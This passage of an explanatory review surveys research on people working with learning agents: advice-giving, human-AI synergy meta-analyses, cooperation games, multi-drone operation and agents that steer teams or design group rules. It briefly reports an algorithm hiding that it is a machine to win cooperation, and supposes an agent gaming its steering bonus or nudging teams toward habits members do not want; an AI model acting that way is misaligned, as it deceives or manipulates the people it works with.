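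Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated people who had to reach a target on a grid and were attracted or repelled by certain landmarks. Across 20 random sets of preferences, advice tailored to a known person earned more reward on average than optimal advice, especially when acceptance was low. The belief assistant started without knowing the person, yet it matched the tailored advice in a test with acceptance rates of up to 0.3. Overestimating how often the person would accept advice hurt results more than other errors. In another test, where the person's willingness to listen declined over time and the adviser could stay silent, the adviser learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

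### What people do with suggestions

*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared different tips for people playing a game. In one version, 35 per cent of participants who saw the researchers' learned tip played the final round perfectly, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups. In another version, 19 per cent of those who saw the learned tip did so, compared with less than 1 per cent in the other groups. A tip that copied the optimal policy was less effective than the learned tip. The researchers think this was because it ignored which actions had the greatest consequences. Tips from other players helped, but some were too general or wrong.

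These results support Dieckow and Murena's claim that the best way to play is a poor guide to the best advice. But their model assumes that a person either accepts a suggestion immediately or acts as if they had never heard it, and people do not quite behave this way. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) found that when people chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, suggestions often left their immediate decision unchanged but influenced their strategy later. Counting accepted suggestions would miss this influence, which can also change the fallback behaviour an adviser is trying to estimate.

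The same experiments showed that an agent's help is not always proportional to its skill. People paired with an agent at their own level could do worse than they did alone, while with a slightly better agent, the pair could do better than the agent alone. A small drop in the agent's performance sometimes caused a disproportionately large drop in the pair's. Yet a large drop could slightly improve the pair's performance, perhaps because people can more easily tell when a much weaker agent is wrong.

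Acceptance also depends on how easily people can judge a suggestion. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out that people may reject a valuable proposal because it is too hard to evaluate. A more modest proposal may get an informative answer, which the agent can use to give better help later. For example, a person might refuse a ten-step plan but readily check its first step. The worked example above leaves out this effect because it assumes the person is equally likely to accept either suggestion.

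### Better than alone, worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers to see how often advice improves performance. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the systems were much less capable than current ones.

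The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
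| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, if the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, if the AI system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with an AI system than without one, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person and the system working alone. Only 34 of the 370 results are for creative tasks. Their average is not significantly different from zero, although it is significantly better than the average for choosing between options.

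The last two rows show the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with tasks from one set of experiments. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they got 55 per cent right alone, the system got 73 per cent, and the two together got 69 per cent, four points less than if people had accepted every prediction. When people had to identify birds, they got 81 per cent right alone, the system got 73 per cent, and the two together got 90 per cent.

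In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at noticing when the system is wrong. Someone who cannot recognise a fake review has little basis for judging which of the system's predictions to reject. If they are right, the problem could grow as systems improve, because more people will be overruling a system that is usually right.

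The person and the agent can each handle the parts of a decision they do best, instead of both making the whole decision. Only three of the experiments fixed this division in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but their four results left too much uncertainty to draw a conclusion.

Another approach is to collect judgements independently and combine them afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's result. People and AI models made different errors, so one could compensate for the other. Showing people the system's answer first can weaken this benefit, because they may adopt its mistakes.

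More recent AI does not always help people do better. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well the three kinds of team checked whether results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but no better than the human-only teams.

### Finding out who was right

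Suppose a system identifies 90 per cent of objects correctly in daylight photographs and 50 per cent in night photographs, while a person identifies 70 per cent correctly in both. If half the photographs are taken at night, the system and the person each get 70 per cent right overall. The person could get 80 per cent right by following the system on daylight photographs and ignoring it on night ones, but would have no reliable way to discover that rule without ever seeing the correct answers.

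*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-examined the same 74 studies to see what participants had been able to learn. A typical study had one session with 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the system changed over time.

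The table shows the estimated synergy with and without feedback, again as Hedges' g, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets. The last row comes from the preprint *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025).

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
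| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, raising the odds that it does by a factor of about 2.4. The evidence is much stronger for systems that explained their answers, where the factor is 21. With these systems, synergy was clearly negative without feedback and tended to be positive with it. However, the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and only 24 results had both.

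This pattern may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. An explanation can draw attention to something useful, such as how dark a photograph is, and feedback then lets the person learn how much it matters. Without feedback, a plausible explanation may persuade people to accept a wrong answer. People may understand the system's reasoning well enough to answer quiz questions about it and still not know how often that reasoning fails.

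None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the comparison cannot show that feedback caused the difference. Studies with feedback may have used tasks in which people and AI complemented each other better. When Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to their analysis one at a time, the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but an experiment that gives feedback to a random half of participants would be a far better test.

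The analysis might also underestimate the benefit, because most studies reported one average for the whole session, which mixes people's early decisions with those they made after they had time to learn. In three studies with data on individual trials, people increasingly followed an AI system that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

### From answers to actions

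Most of this evidence concerns decision aids. In 283 of the 370 results, the system proposed a single answer, and in 85 it offered several. Only two results came from systems that acted unless the person vetoed the action, although this arrangement is closer to how people approve the actions of some deployed assistants. Every result came from an artificial setting in which the person had one task. In the studies with feedback, people classified images, screened baggage X-rays, predicted basketball games and sorted recyclables.

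An agent in a shared environment changes the situation the person has to decide about. In a cooking game, for example, if the agent puts an onion in the pot, the person's best next move may be to fetch a dish. Feedback is also harder to interpret, because the score shows how the pair is doing rather than how the person is doing. There is no list of correct moves, and a delivered soup does not show whether the person or the agent made the better decisions. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to test whether feedback helps people work with such agents, but little basis for predicting how much it helps.

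### The same score, a different division of work

People can change how they work with an agent without any change in the score. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) observed this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* while demonstrating new software for experiments. They rebuilt the Cramped Room kitchen, trained an agent there through self-play, and recruited people to play 20 games with it. The agent did not learn during the experiment. Twenty-three people remained after the researchers excluded inactive participants.

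The number of dishes these pairs delivered did not change significantly from the first game to the last. But people began to deliver a larger share of the dishes themselves and seemed to leave more of the onions to the agent.

Suppose a person and an agent deliver six dishes in a cooking game, two by the person and four by the agent. If the person later delivers four and the agent two, the score is still six. The person may have learned which job suits them, or the agent may be doing the jobs they leave undone. The person may also be getting less practice at filling the pot, which would matter if they had to cook alone.

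The researchers think the score stayed flat because the agent could already do most of the work, so anything people learned made little difference to the total. Another 18 pairs, each with two people, improved steadily over their 20 games. However, the researchers recruited these pairs separately, and two beginners had more to learn about working together than one beginner with a trained agent.

The study cannot show why people shifted towards deliveries. Participants earned a three-cent bonus per delivered dish, which may have drawn their attention to the last step even though the onions were just as necessary. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a proof of concept rather than a definitive experiment. Testing each person alone before and after the 20 games would show whether they had improved at the game or only switched tasks.

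Participants also waited in a simulated waiting room, as if they were being matched with another player, and later had to say whether their partner had been a person or an AI. Some may have believed they were cooking with a person, and that belief alone can change how people cooperate.

### Talking to an unknown partner

Beliefs about a partner matter more when the two sides don't share a score. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over many rounds, two players who trust each other enough to cooperate score much higher than two who don't.

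*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of repeated two-player games. S++, a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses between ready-made strategies, performed best overall. It keeps an estimate of the payoff it can achieve, called its aspiration level, and tries other strategies when its results fall short. It needs few rounds to learn, which makes it practical for games with people.

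S++ cooperated well with a copy of itself but not with people. In four games, a person and S++ both cooperated in less than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

The researchers then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that are free to send. At the start of each round, players could choose messages from a fixed set, for example to propose a plan. The new algorithm, S#, favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal, provided they are also expected to meet its aspiration level. It also sends messages that match the strategy it is following, so the person has some idea of its aim.

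In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three games with one another and with S#. Being able to talk doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with S#. Many participants could not tell the algorithm from a person. The interface hid who the partner was, so the experiment shows that talk can help people cooperate with an unidentified machine. It did not test whether talk helps when people know their partner is a machine.

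Talk seems essential for this algorithm. A 2020 follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them, although it cooperates much more with other machines running S#. Self-play agents in the cooking game showed a similar gap. The follow-up studied a resource-sharing game in which players can settle for a fair but inefficient arrangement with little risk, or try for a riskier one that is both fair and efficient. When people can't ask about a partner's plans, the low-risk arrangement may look more sensible, even if both players could earn more from the other.

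### Telling people that their partner is a machine

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of what a partner is from the effect of what people believe it to be. The researchers recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, without exchanging messages. About half of each group were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest were told the opposite.

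People cooperated in 46 per cent of their decisions with the algorithm and 41 per cent with other people. But they cooperated less when they believed their partner was a machine, whether or not it was. This difference was not significant in the first round but was in the second and third, even after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far.

People cooperated more with S++ than with a real person when they thought it was human. Disclosing that it was an algorithm lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel this advantage. Cooperation with S++ was then lower at first than cooperation between people, and the two were level by the end only because cooperation between people had declined.

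Fifty rounds of experience did not remove the difference. Someone who keeps defecting never finds out how the partner would have responded to steady cooperation, so this result need not count against the idea that feedback helps people learn. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot, and that the data suggested people did better if they treated it as human, but these people behaved much like those who had received no such advice.

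Some of the loss may come from how the algorithm reacts to defection. S++ began with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and lowered it as people defected. The level fell further when people knew they were playing with a machine, and a lower level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. A program that kept attempting it might lose less from disclosure, but it would also be easier to exploit.

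Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues disclosed the partner's identity, but they tested only one algorithm in one game and did not allow talk. Crandall and colleagues allowed talk but hid the partner's identity, so neither experiment shows whether a machine that openly identifies itself could win back cooperation by explaining its intentions. Disclosure may also help in some situations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they would not worry about embarrassing it.

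Even if hiding a machine's identity improves cooperation, a designer still needs to justify deceiving people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machine should decide whether to accept this. But the machine cannot ask their permission at the start of a conversation, because asking would reveal what it is. People would have to agree in advance on the kinds of situation in which they accept not being told.

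## What changes when one person works with several agents?

A person can watch one agent all the time but has to divide their attention among several. An instruction to one agent can also change what the others should do.

### Two new limits

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 50 seconds and then needs its operator for 10. If the drones never need help at the same time, one person can keep six of them working:

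(50 + 10) ÷ 10 = 6

With a seventh drone, drones have to wait for the operator. The practical limit is probably lower than six, because requests can overlap and the operator first has to find out what a drone has been doing since they last looked. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which operators with demanding control tasks could work effectively with two drones. In complex settings, even experienced operators had difficulty with three or more, and the team's performance fell.

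The second limit remains even when the person has plenty of time. Suppose one drone is about to search an area with six missing people and another is about to search an area with four, so together they would find ten. The operator, who doesn't know these numbers, sends the first drone to the second area. The result now depends on the other drone, which received no instruction. If it keeps to its plan, both drones search the same area and find only four people. If it moves to the area that is now free, they still find ten.

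How much these limits matter depends on the person's role. The person may control only their own character and play alongside the agents, take over one agent at a time while the rest act on their own, or direct the whole team from outside.

### One player in a mixed team

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues put people and agents on the same teams in a capture-the-flag video game. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The researchers trained 30 agents together, using a new map for each training game and drawing teammates and opponents from this group.

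Forty people with experience of similar games then took part in tournaments. Each person played seven games in randomly mixed teams, without knowing which players were agents. Nobody could send messages, so people and agents could coordinate only by watching each other.

On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. In these tournaments, people beat two agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5 per cent. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But the agents were also very good players. They responded to an opponent appearing in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit their target 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people. A partner with those skills improves a team's chances even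 if it takes little account of its teammate.

Google DeepMind (2019) reported that participants in its own study rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Participants didn't know which players were agents, so a general liking or dislike of machines cannot easily explain the ratings. They may still have rated a partner as collaborative because it helped them win.

In a separate test, two professional game testers who could talk to each other played against two agents. After six hours of practice on one complicated map, the testers won consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they timed their captures to avoid the agents. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time.

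### Commands between people and agents

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, let people and agents tell each other their plans while playing Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five compete to destroy each other's base crystal. The agents could already outplay nearly everyone in quick individual moves, but their larger plans differed from people's and were hard for human teammates to follow.

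In this system, both people and agents send commands, which have three parts, ⟨L, E, T⟩. L is a place on the map, which the system divides into 144 cells. E is what to do there, such as killing a dragon. T is a time limit of 20 seconds, in which people complete about 80 per cent of such plans. People send a command by dragging a signal to a place on a small map, and the system passes it to the whole team.

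An agent that accepts a person's command follows only the part about where to go, and decides for itself what to do when it arrives.

Training had three stages:

1. A neural network learned from recorded games what commands people give, so that agents would send similar ones.
2. The agents learned through self-play to carry out commands. As well as the game's usual rewards, they received a reward for getting closer to L, based on the distance before a move minus the distance after it.
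3. A selector learned which of the available commands each agent should follow. It valued a command by the rewards that came before and after the agent reached L:

value of 20 seconds = rewards before arrival + 2 × rewards after arrival

The larger weight on what happens after arrival discourages pointless trips, since going to the dragon is worth little if the team cannot kill it in time. The selector also deals with the second limit, because the same command can be right for an agent near the dragon and wrong for one needed elsewhere.

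The researchers recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1 per cent and half from the top 30 per cent. Each played with four agents against a fixed team of five. The agents could exchange commands with the person but not with one another. The table shows how often these teams won.

| The person's four teammates | Top 30% players | Top 1% players |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that did not communicate | 23% | 42% |
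| Agents that chose commands at random | 5% | 28% |
| Agents that used the selector | 37% | 54% |

Agents that chose commands at random did worse than agents that ignored their teammates. Agents with the selector could refuse commands, and they followed 73 per cent of those from top players and 61 per cent of those from other players. Top players followed 75 per cent of one another's commands.

People in turn followed between 73 and 79 per cent of the commands from agents with the selector, but only 36 to 41 per cent of those from the random agents. They also rated the agents with the selector highest overall, but they won most often with these agents, so the ratings don't show whether they valued the communication itself. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of agents following people from the benefit of people following agents.

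### Teaching a team by taking over one robot at a time

A person can also show a team how to cooperate while controlling only one member at a time. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with robots playing hide-and-seek. A team of seekers has to catch every hider before time runs out. In simulation, the hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so chasing alone is rarely enough. One seeker has to block the way out while another drives the hider towards it.

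At first, every seeker follows a simple rule of chasing the nearest hider it can see. A human expert watches the game and can choose any seeker and click where it should go, while the others keep following the rule. The expert therefore never has to steer the whole team, and can leave it alone when it is doing well.

The seekers learn from these games by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A neural network first trains on many games that nobody guided. From one seeker's observations, it learns to predict where the whole team will go, several steps ahead. The researchers then freeze the part of the network that interprets the scene and train the rest on the games with the expert. They use equal amounts of data from moments when the expert stepped in and moments when the seekers followed the rule.

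The expert spent 40 minutes guiding games, ten for each of ten combinations of seekers and hiders. With three seekers against three hiders, the best trained policy caught all the hiders in 84.2 per cent of simulated games, compared with 36.4 per cent for the simple rule.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the training method rather than the expert. With four seekers against four hiders, the rule succeeded in 49 per cent of games. A network trained without human guidance to predict its own position several steps ahead succeeded in 81 per cent. The full method reached 94 per cent, but it added both the expert's guidance and predictions about teammates. Giving the expert's data to the simpler network did not help.

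A test that varied the amount of guidance the robots received gives better evidence that it helps. Ji and colleagues paired a trained seeker with one that followed the rule, against a single hider. Compared with the network that had no guidance, the success rate was 22 per cent higher after 10 minutes of guidance, 28 per cent higher after 20 and 43 per cent higher after 40. (These are relative increases, not percentage points.) The trained seeker also seems to have learned to take its teammate into account, since the pair's success rate fell from 79 to 66 per cent when the researchers hid the teammate's position.

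The researchers repeated the experiment with real robots and 45 minutes of guidance. In three-against-three games, teams that mixed guided and unguided seekers won 16 out of 20, while teams using the rule won 11, though this difference could be due to chance. With two seekers, mixed teams won one more game out of 20 than teams using the rule.

Ji and colleagues did not run a study with participants, so it is unclear whether people without this expertise could guide the robots as well, or how tiring repeated switching would be for them.

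### Guiding only one agent

If agents respond to one another, a person may not need to guide all of them. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cars merging on a motorway. Telling one car to slow down at the right moment might be enough, since the cars around it will adjust.

Their method applies this idea during training. All the agents receive the reward for the team's main task, and one of them also receives a reward for an additional goal:

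U_total = U_task + U_additional

Suppose two cooks earn 10 points each if they circle the kitchen in the same direction and nothing if they collide. The designer wants them to go clockwise, and gives the first cook 1 extra point for doing so. At the start of training, the second cook is equally likely to go either way, so the first cook can expect 6 points for going clockwise and 5 for going counterclockwise. The first cook begins to favour clockwise. The second cook then earns more by going clockwise too, although it gets no extra point.

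This works in the example because neither cook has formed a habit yet. If both were already circling counterclockwise, the first cook would lose 10 points by turning round alone and gain only 1. A small reward can decide the choice between two conventions early on, but may not be enough to change an established one.

Liu and colleagues also added a small network that helps the targeted agent pursue both goals. They tested the method in a navigation game and in Hanabi, where the additional goal was to follow "5 Save", a human convention for warning a partner not to discard a 5. The agents learned the convention and still did well at the main task. Without the added network, the extra reward still taught them the convention, but they did clearly worse at the main task.

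The researchers then gave every agent this kind of guidance. The teams did about as well on the main task but often missed the additional goal. Liu and colleagues think it is hard to give several agents goals that do not conflict. This is a reason to try guiding one agent first, although a better way of guiding all of them might be just as effective.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers wrote the convention into the reward before training, and the other agents could learn to respond to it. The results therefore do not show that a person can steer a team that has already been trained by giving instructions to one member. The designer also has to know how the agents affect one another and choose which one to guide. Ji and colleagues' expert could correct poor teamwork without defining good teamwork as a reward, which may be easier when people can recognise good teamwork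 but cannot write down what it is.

### An adviser for the operator of six drones

Someone who directs a team of agents has to keep track of each one and decide where help is most useful. Explaining the agents' plans can make this easier, but the person still has to choose what to do next. In *Human and Multi-Agent Collaboration in a Human-MARL Teaming Framework*, Navidi, Lustigman and colleagues (2021) described software that lets a person work with several learning drones. They claimed that it greatly reduced human effort, but gave no measurements. Barr and colleagues measured what happened when an adviser helped people direct a team.

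The participants directed six simulated drones that searched a town for 18 to 20 targets, such as lost travellers. The drones flew over their assigned areas by themselves, and an image recognition program looked for people. If the program's confidence was high enough, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to confirm the sighting. If it was lower, the drone took a closer look and sent an alert that the operator could ignore. Operators also set the drones' height and speed, dealt with breakdowns, and read messages with new information.

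If a drone alerts the operator at a lower confidence threshold, it is less likely to miss someone but produces more false alarms. Other drones may have to wait while the operator checks these alarms, so a setting that improves one drone's search can slow down the team.

The adviser suggests what the operator should do next. It learned from recorded missions, using supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers had few recordings, so they generated about 1,000 artificial missions by slightly changing what the operators had done, while keeping each operator's usual speed and accuracy. A model then learned to estimate how well a mission would turn out from a given situation. During a mission, the adviser uses these estimates to rank the possible actions and shows the best three, which the operator can ignore.

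Reading advice also takes attention. In an early version, the adviser's messages and the drones' alerts appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt they had to respond to the drones and often missed the advice, so the researchers put all the messages in one colour-coded list.

About 20 people seem to have taken part in the comparison, judging by the number of recordings the researchers describe. Each flew four 20-minute missions, two with the adviser and two without. With the adviser, they searched 26.2 per cent more of the area (p = 0.002) and found 20 per cent more targets (p = 0.04). They also changed the search settings or an area's difficulty level an average of 6.75 times per mission with the adviser, compared with 2.25 without it.

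The evidence is stronger for the larger area than for the extra targets. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Ordinary two-sided tests would double them, putting the one for targets above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Average workload was 57.5 out of 100 with the adviser and 58.9 without it. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Operators got more done with the adviser without reporting a noticeably higher workload, so the advice seems to have been worth the time it took to read.

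After the missions, the researchers asked people how many drones they thought they could manage well. The average answer was 7.54 with the adviser and 6.83 without it. The researchers didn't test these estimates, since everyone flew exactly six drones. To measure capacity, they would have to vary the team size and find the point at which another drone no longer improves the search.

People may have been too optimistic about how many drones they could manage. They believed they could handle nearly seven without help, but the same six drones covered about a quarter more ground with the adviser, so operators without it had not been getting the most out of those six.

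## What happens when a learning agent joins or steers a group of people?

An agent that works with two people has to fit how they work together as well as how each of them works. If the two have agreed without speaking that one fetches onions and the other serves, an agent that works well with either of them alone can disrupt this arrangement. An agent may also influence a group without joining it, for example by dividing up money or suggesting who should interact with whom.

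### Steering a team from the inside

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained agents for kitchens with two or three cooks. They argue that varied training partners, as in FCP and MEP, are not enough for larger teams, because no population of partners can cover all the ways three cooks might divide the work. Their method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), also rewards the agent for moving the team towards ways of working that have earned high scores.

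Training has three stages. The first produces five teams of simulated cooks, in which each cook learns from the reward

r + 5 · influence + 0.01 · variety

Here r is the game's ordinary reward, and the variety bonus, borrowed from MEP, favours actions that are unusual among the five teams. Influence is the amount by which a cook's action raises the chance that a teammate makes an important move within the next four time steps:

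influence = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)

One network estimates the chance of that move from the situation alone (ω), and another estimates it from both the situation and the cook's action (q). Suppose the first cook puts an onion on a shared counter, which raises the second cook's chance of making the important move from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the third cook's chance unchanged. The first cook's influence is the average change, (0.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.15.

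An "important" move is the one likely to change the positions of cooks and objects the most, which is not always the most useful. A designer could instead reward the cooks for every item they hand over, but this worked badly in Pipeline, a kitchen where ingredients must pass along a line of cooks to reach a pot. Three-cook teams there averaged 48 points with a handover bonus, 105 with no bonus and 156 with the influence reward. Sheng and Paleja explain that cooks rewarded for handovers can get stuck passing items back and forth.

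In the second stage, a transformer learns to tell which of the five teams produced a given stretch of 20 time steps. It can then estimate how closely any new play resembles each team. If p(m) is the probability it gives to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m) · S(m)

The third stage trains the agent that people will play with. Its partners come from the five teams, and its reward is

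r + 0.5 · max(Q ten steps later − Q now, 0)

Suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 0.2 and 1. If the play looks 75 per cent like the weaker team, Q is 0.4. If, ten steps later, it looks 75 per cent like the stronger team, Q is 0.8 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.2. There is no penalty when Q falls, so an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then better. But the bonus is at most half a point per time step, while a soup earns 20 points.

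The agent receives the steering reward only during training. When people play, it receives the transformer's summary of recent play and acts on what it learned from the reward.

### Ten people and ten pairs

Ten people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Everyone played with MEP, GAMMA and IBTS agents in the Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages layouts. People and agents moved at the same time, and the players were not free to talk.

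In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, teams averaged 479.1 points with IBTS, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both comparisons). In the two-player Pipeline, they averaged 251.4 with IBTS, 217.0 with MEP (p = 0.039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = 0.0039). If the test was two-sided, 0.0039 is the lowest p-value possible with ten people, which would mean that all ten scored higher with IBTS than with GAMMA.

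IBTS had no significant advantage in the other four cases: two-player Forced Coordination, three-player Pipeline and both versions of Asymmetric Advantages. The three-player Pipeline result is surprising because the method is meant to help with long chains of dependent steps, and IBTS had beaten MEP there by 17 per cent in simulation. The researchers corrected their p-values for the two comparisons in each kitchen but not for the number of kitchens. If they had corrected for all twelve comparisons, only IBTS's lead over GAMMA in two-player Pipeline would have remained significant.

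Sheng and Paleja left out TALENTS because its designers had given it ready-made high-level actions, although it had beaten GAMMA in an earlier study. They also did not test pairs of people without an agent or teams of three people, so the study cannot show whether the agent was a better third cook than a person would have been.

People trusted their human teammate more than they trusted any of the agents. Sheng and Paleja conclude that a higher score is not enough to close this gap. The setting may explain part of it. Nearly all the participants took part in person, and the researchers did not control glances and gestures, which could have made the human partner easier to read.

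An agent that steers a team also raises the question of who should lead. Skillprint (2026), a company that sells evaluations of this kind, claims in a November press release that teams of two people and one AI agent did better in a cooperative platform game when a person directed the strategy. The press release contains no figure for this comparison, and the findings are unreviewed. Its headline figures are win rates of 84 per cent for all-human teams and 14 per cent for all-AI teams, so they don't cover mixed teams. In Sheng and Paleja's study, nobody was formally in charge. They warn that an agent like theirs could disrupt the coordination between the people in a team, or encourage efficient habits that some members do not want.

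### Changing the rules of the group

Economists call a set of rules for dividing money, setting prices or counting votes a mechanism. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to use reinforcement learning to design mechanisms, such as rules for auctions and taxes. Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested mechanisms designed this way with human players. In each experiment, any player can gain by leaving the others to contribute, but everyone does badly if all the players do this.

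| Game | What the agent decides | What it learned to maximise | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Which links between players to suggest | The players' capital and the quality of its suggestions | Refuse any suggestion |
| Investment | How to divide the group's earnings | Votes from simulated players | Vote for another rule after trying both |
| Common pool | How much each player receives | The total that simulated players keep | Return less to the pool |

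### Suggesting who should deal with whom

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) studied groups of 16 people, each linked to some of the others (their neighbours). In every round, a player either cooperates, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each of them 0.10, or defects, paying nothing. A player with four cooperating neighbours gains 0.20 by cooperating and 0.40 by defecting, but if everyone defects, nobody gains anything.

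After each round, the agent sees all the links and everyone's last choice, and suggests links to make or break. It learned to make these suggestions in simulation, with bots fitted to the behaviour of earlier human groups. New groups then played 15 rounds for real money.

| Source of suggestions | Groups | Players cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (links stay the same) | 11 | 42.8% |
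| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| The learned agent | 13 | 77.7% |

About 70 per cent of players cooperated at the start, so cooperation fell in the first three conditions and rose only with the learned agent. Because the bots needed data from earlier groups, the agent's groups must have played later than at least some of the others, so the comparison was not simply randomised.

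The agent nearly always suggested linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. It connected many defectors to cooperators early in the game, but later cut more of those links. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of whom cooperated. The average defector never earned less than the average cooperator, so something other than immediate profit must have led people to cooperate. McKee and colleagues suggest a sense of fairness or a wish to conform.

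To test this explanation of the agent's success, the researchers wrote a simple program that copied the pattern. It uses only the two players' last choices and the round number. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, the probability that it suggests breaking the link is 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it supported cooperation about as well as the neural network had. Cooperation fell with two other programs, one that created about as many links as the agent but ignored people's choices and one that created as many links as possible.

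Reinforcement learning was therefore useful for finding the strategy, but a few lines of code could carry it out. Hand-written programs can also do well without reinforcement learning. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had already raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent with programmed bots that changed links in their own part of the network. The table's rule for separating defectors comes from that work, but it performed much worse in McKee and colleagues' experiment. The two set-ups differ, so it is hard to say how much the learned strategy improves on the best simple one.

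### A rule that wins votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), four players each receive coins in every round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three all receive the same number, at most 10. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

The researchers compared the agent's rule with three familiar ideas of fairness. For example, if the rich player invests 5 of their 10 coins and the other three players each invest both of their 2 coins, the fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

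| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule rewards poorer players for giving all they have, but it returns only half of what the rich player puts in. The rich player may then stop investing, which shrinks the fund for everyone. A popular rule has to help the poorer players without discouraging the rich one from investing.

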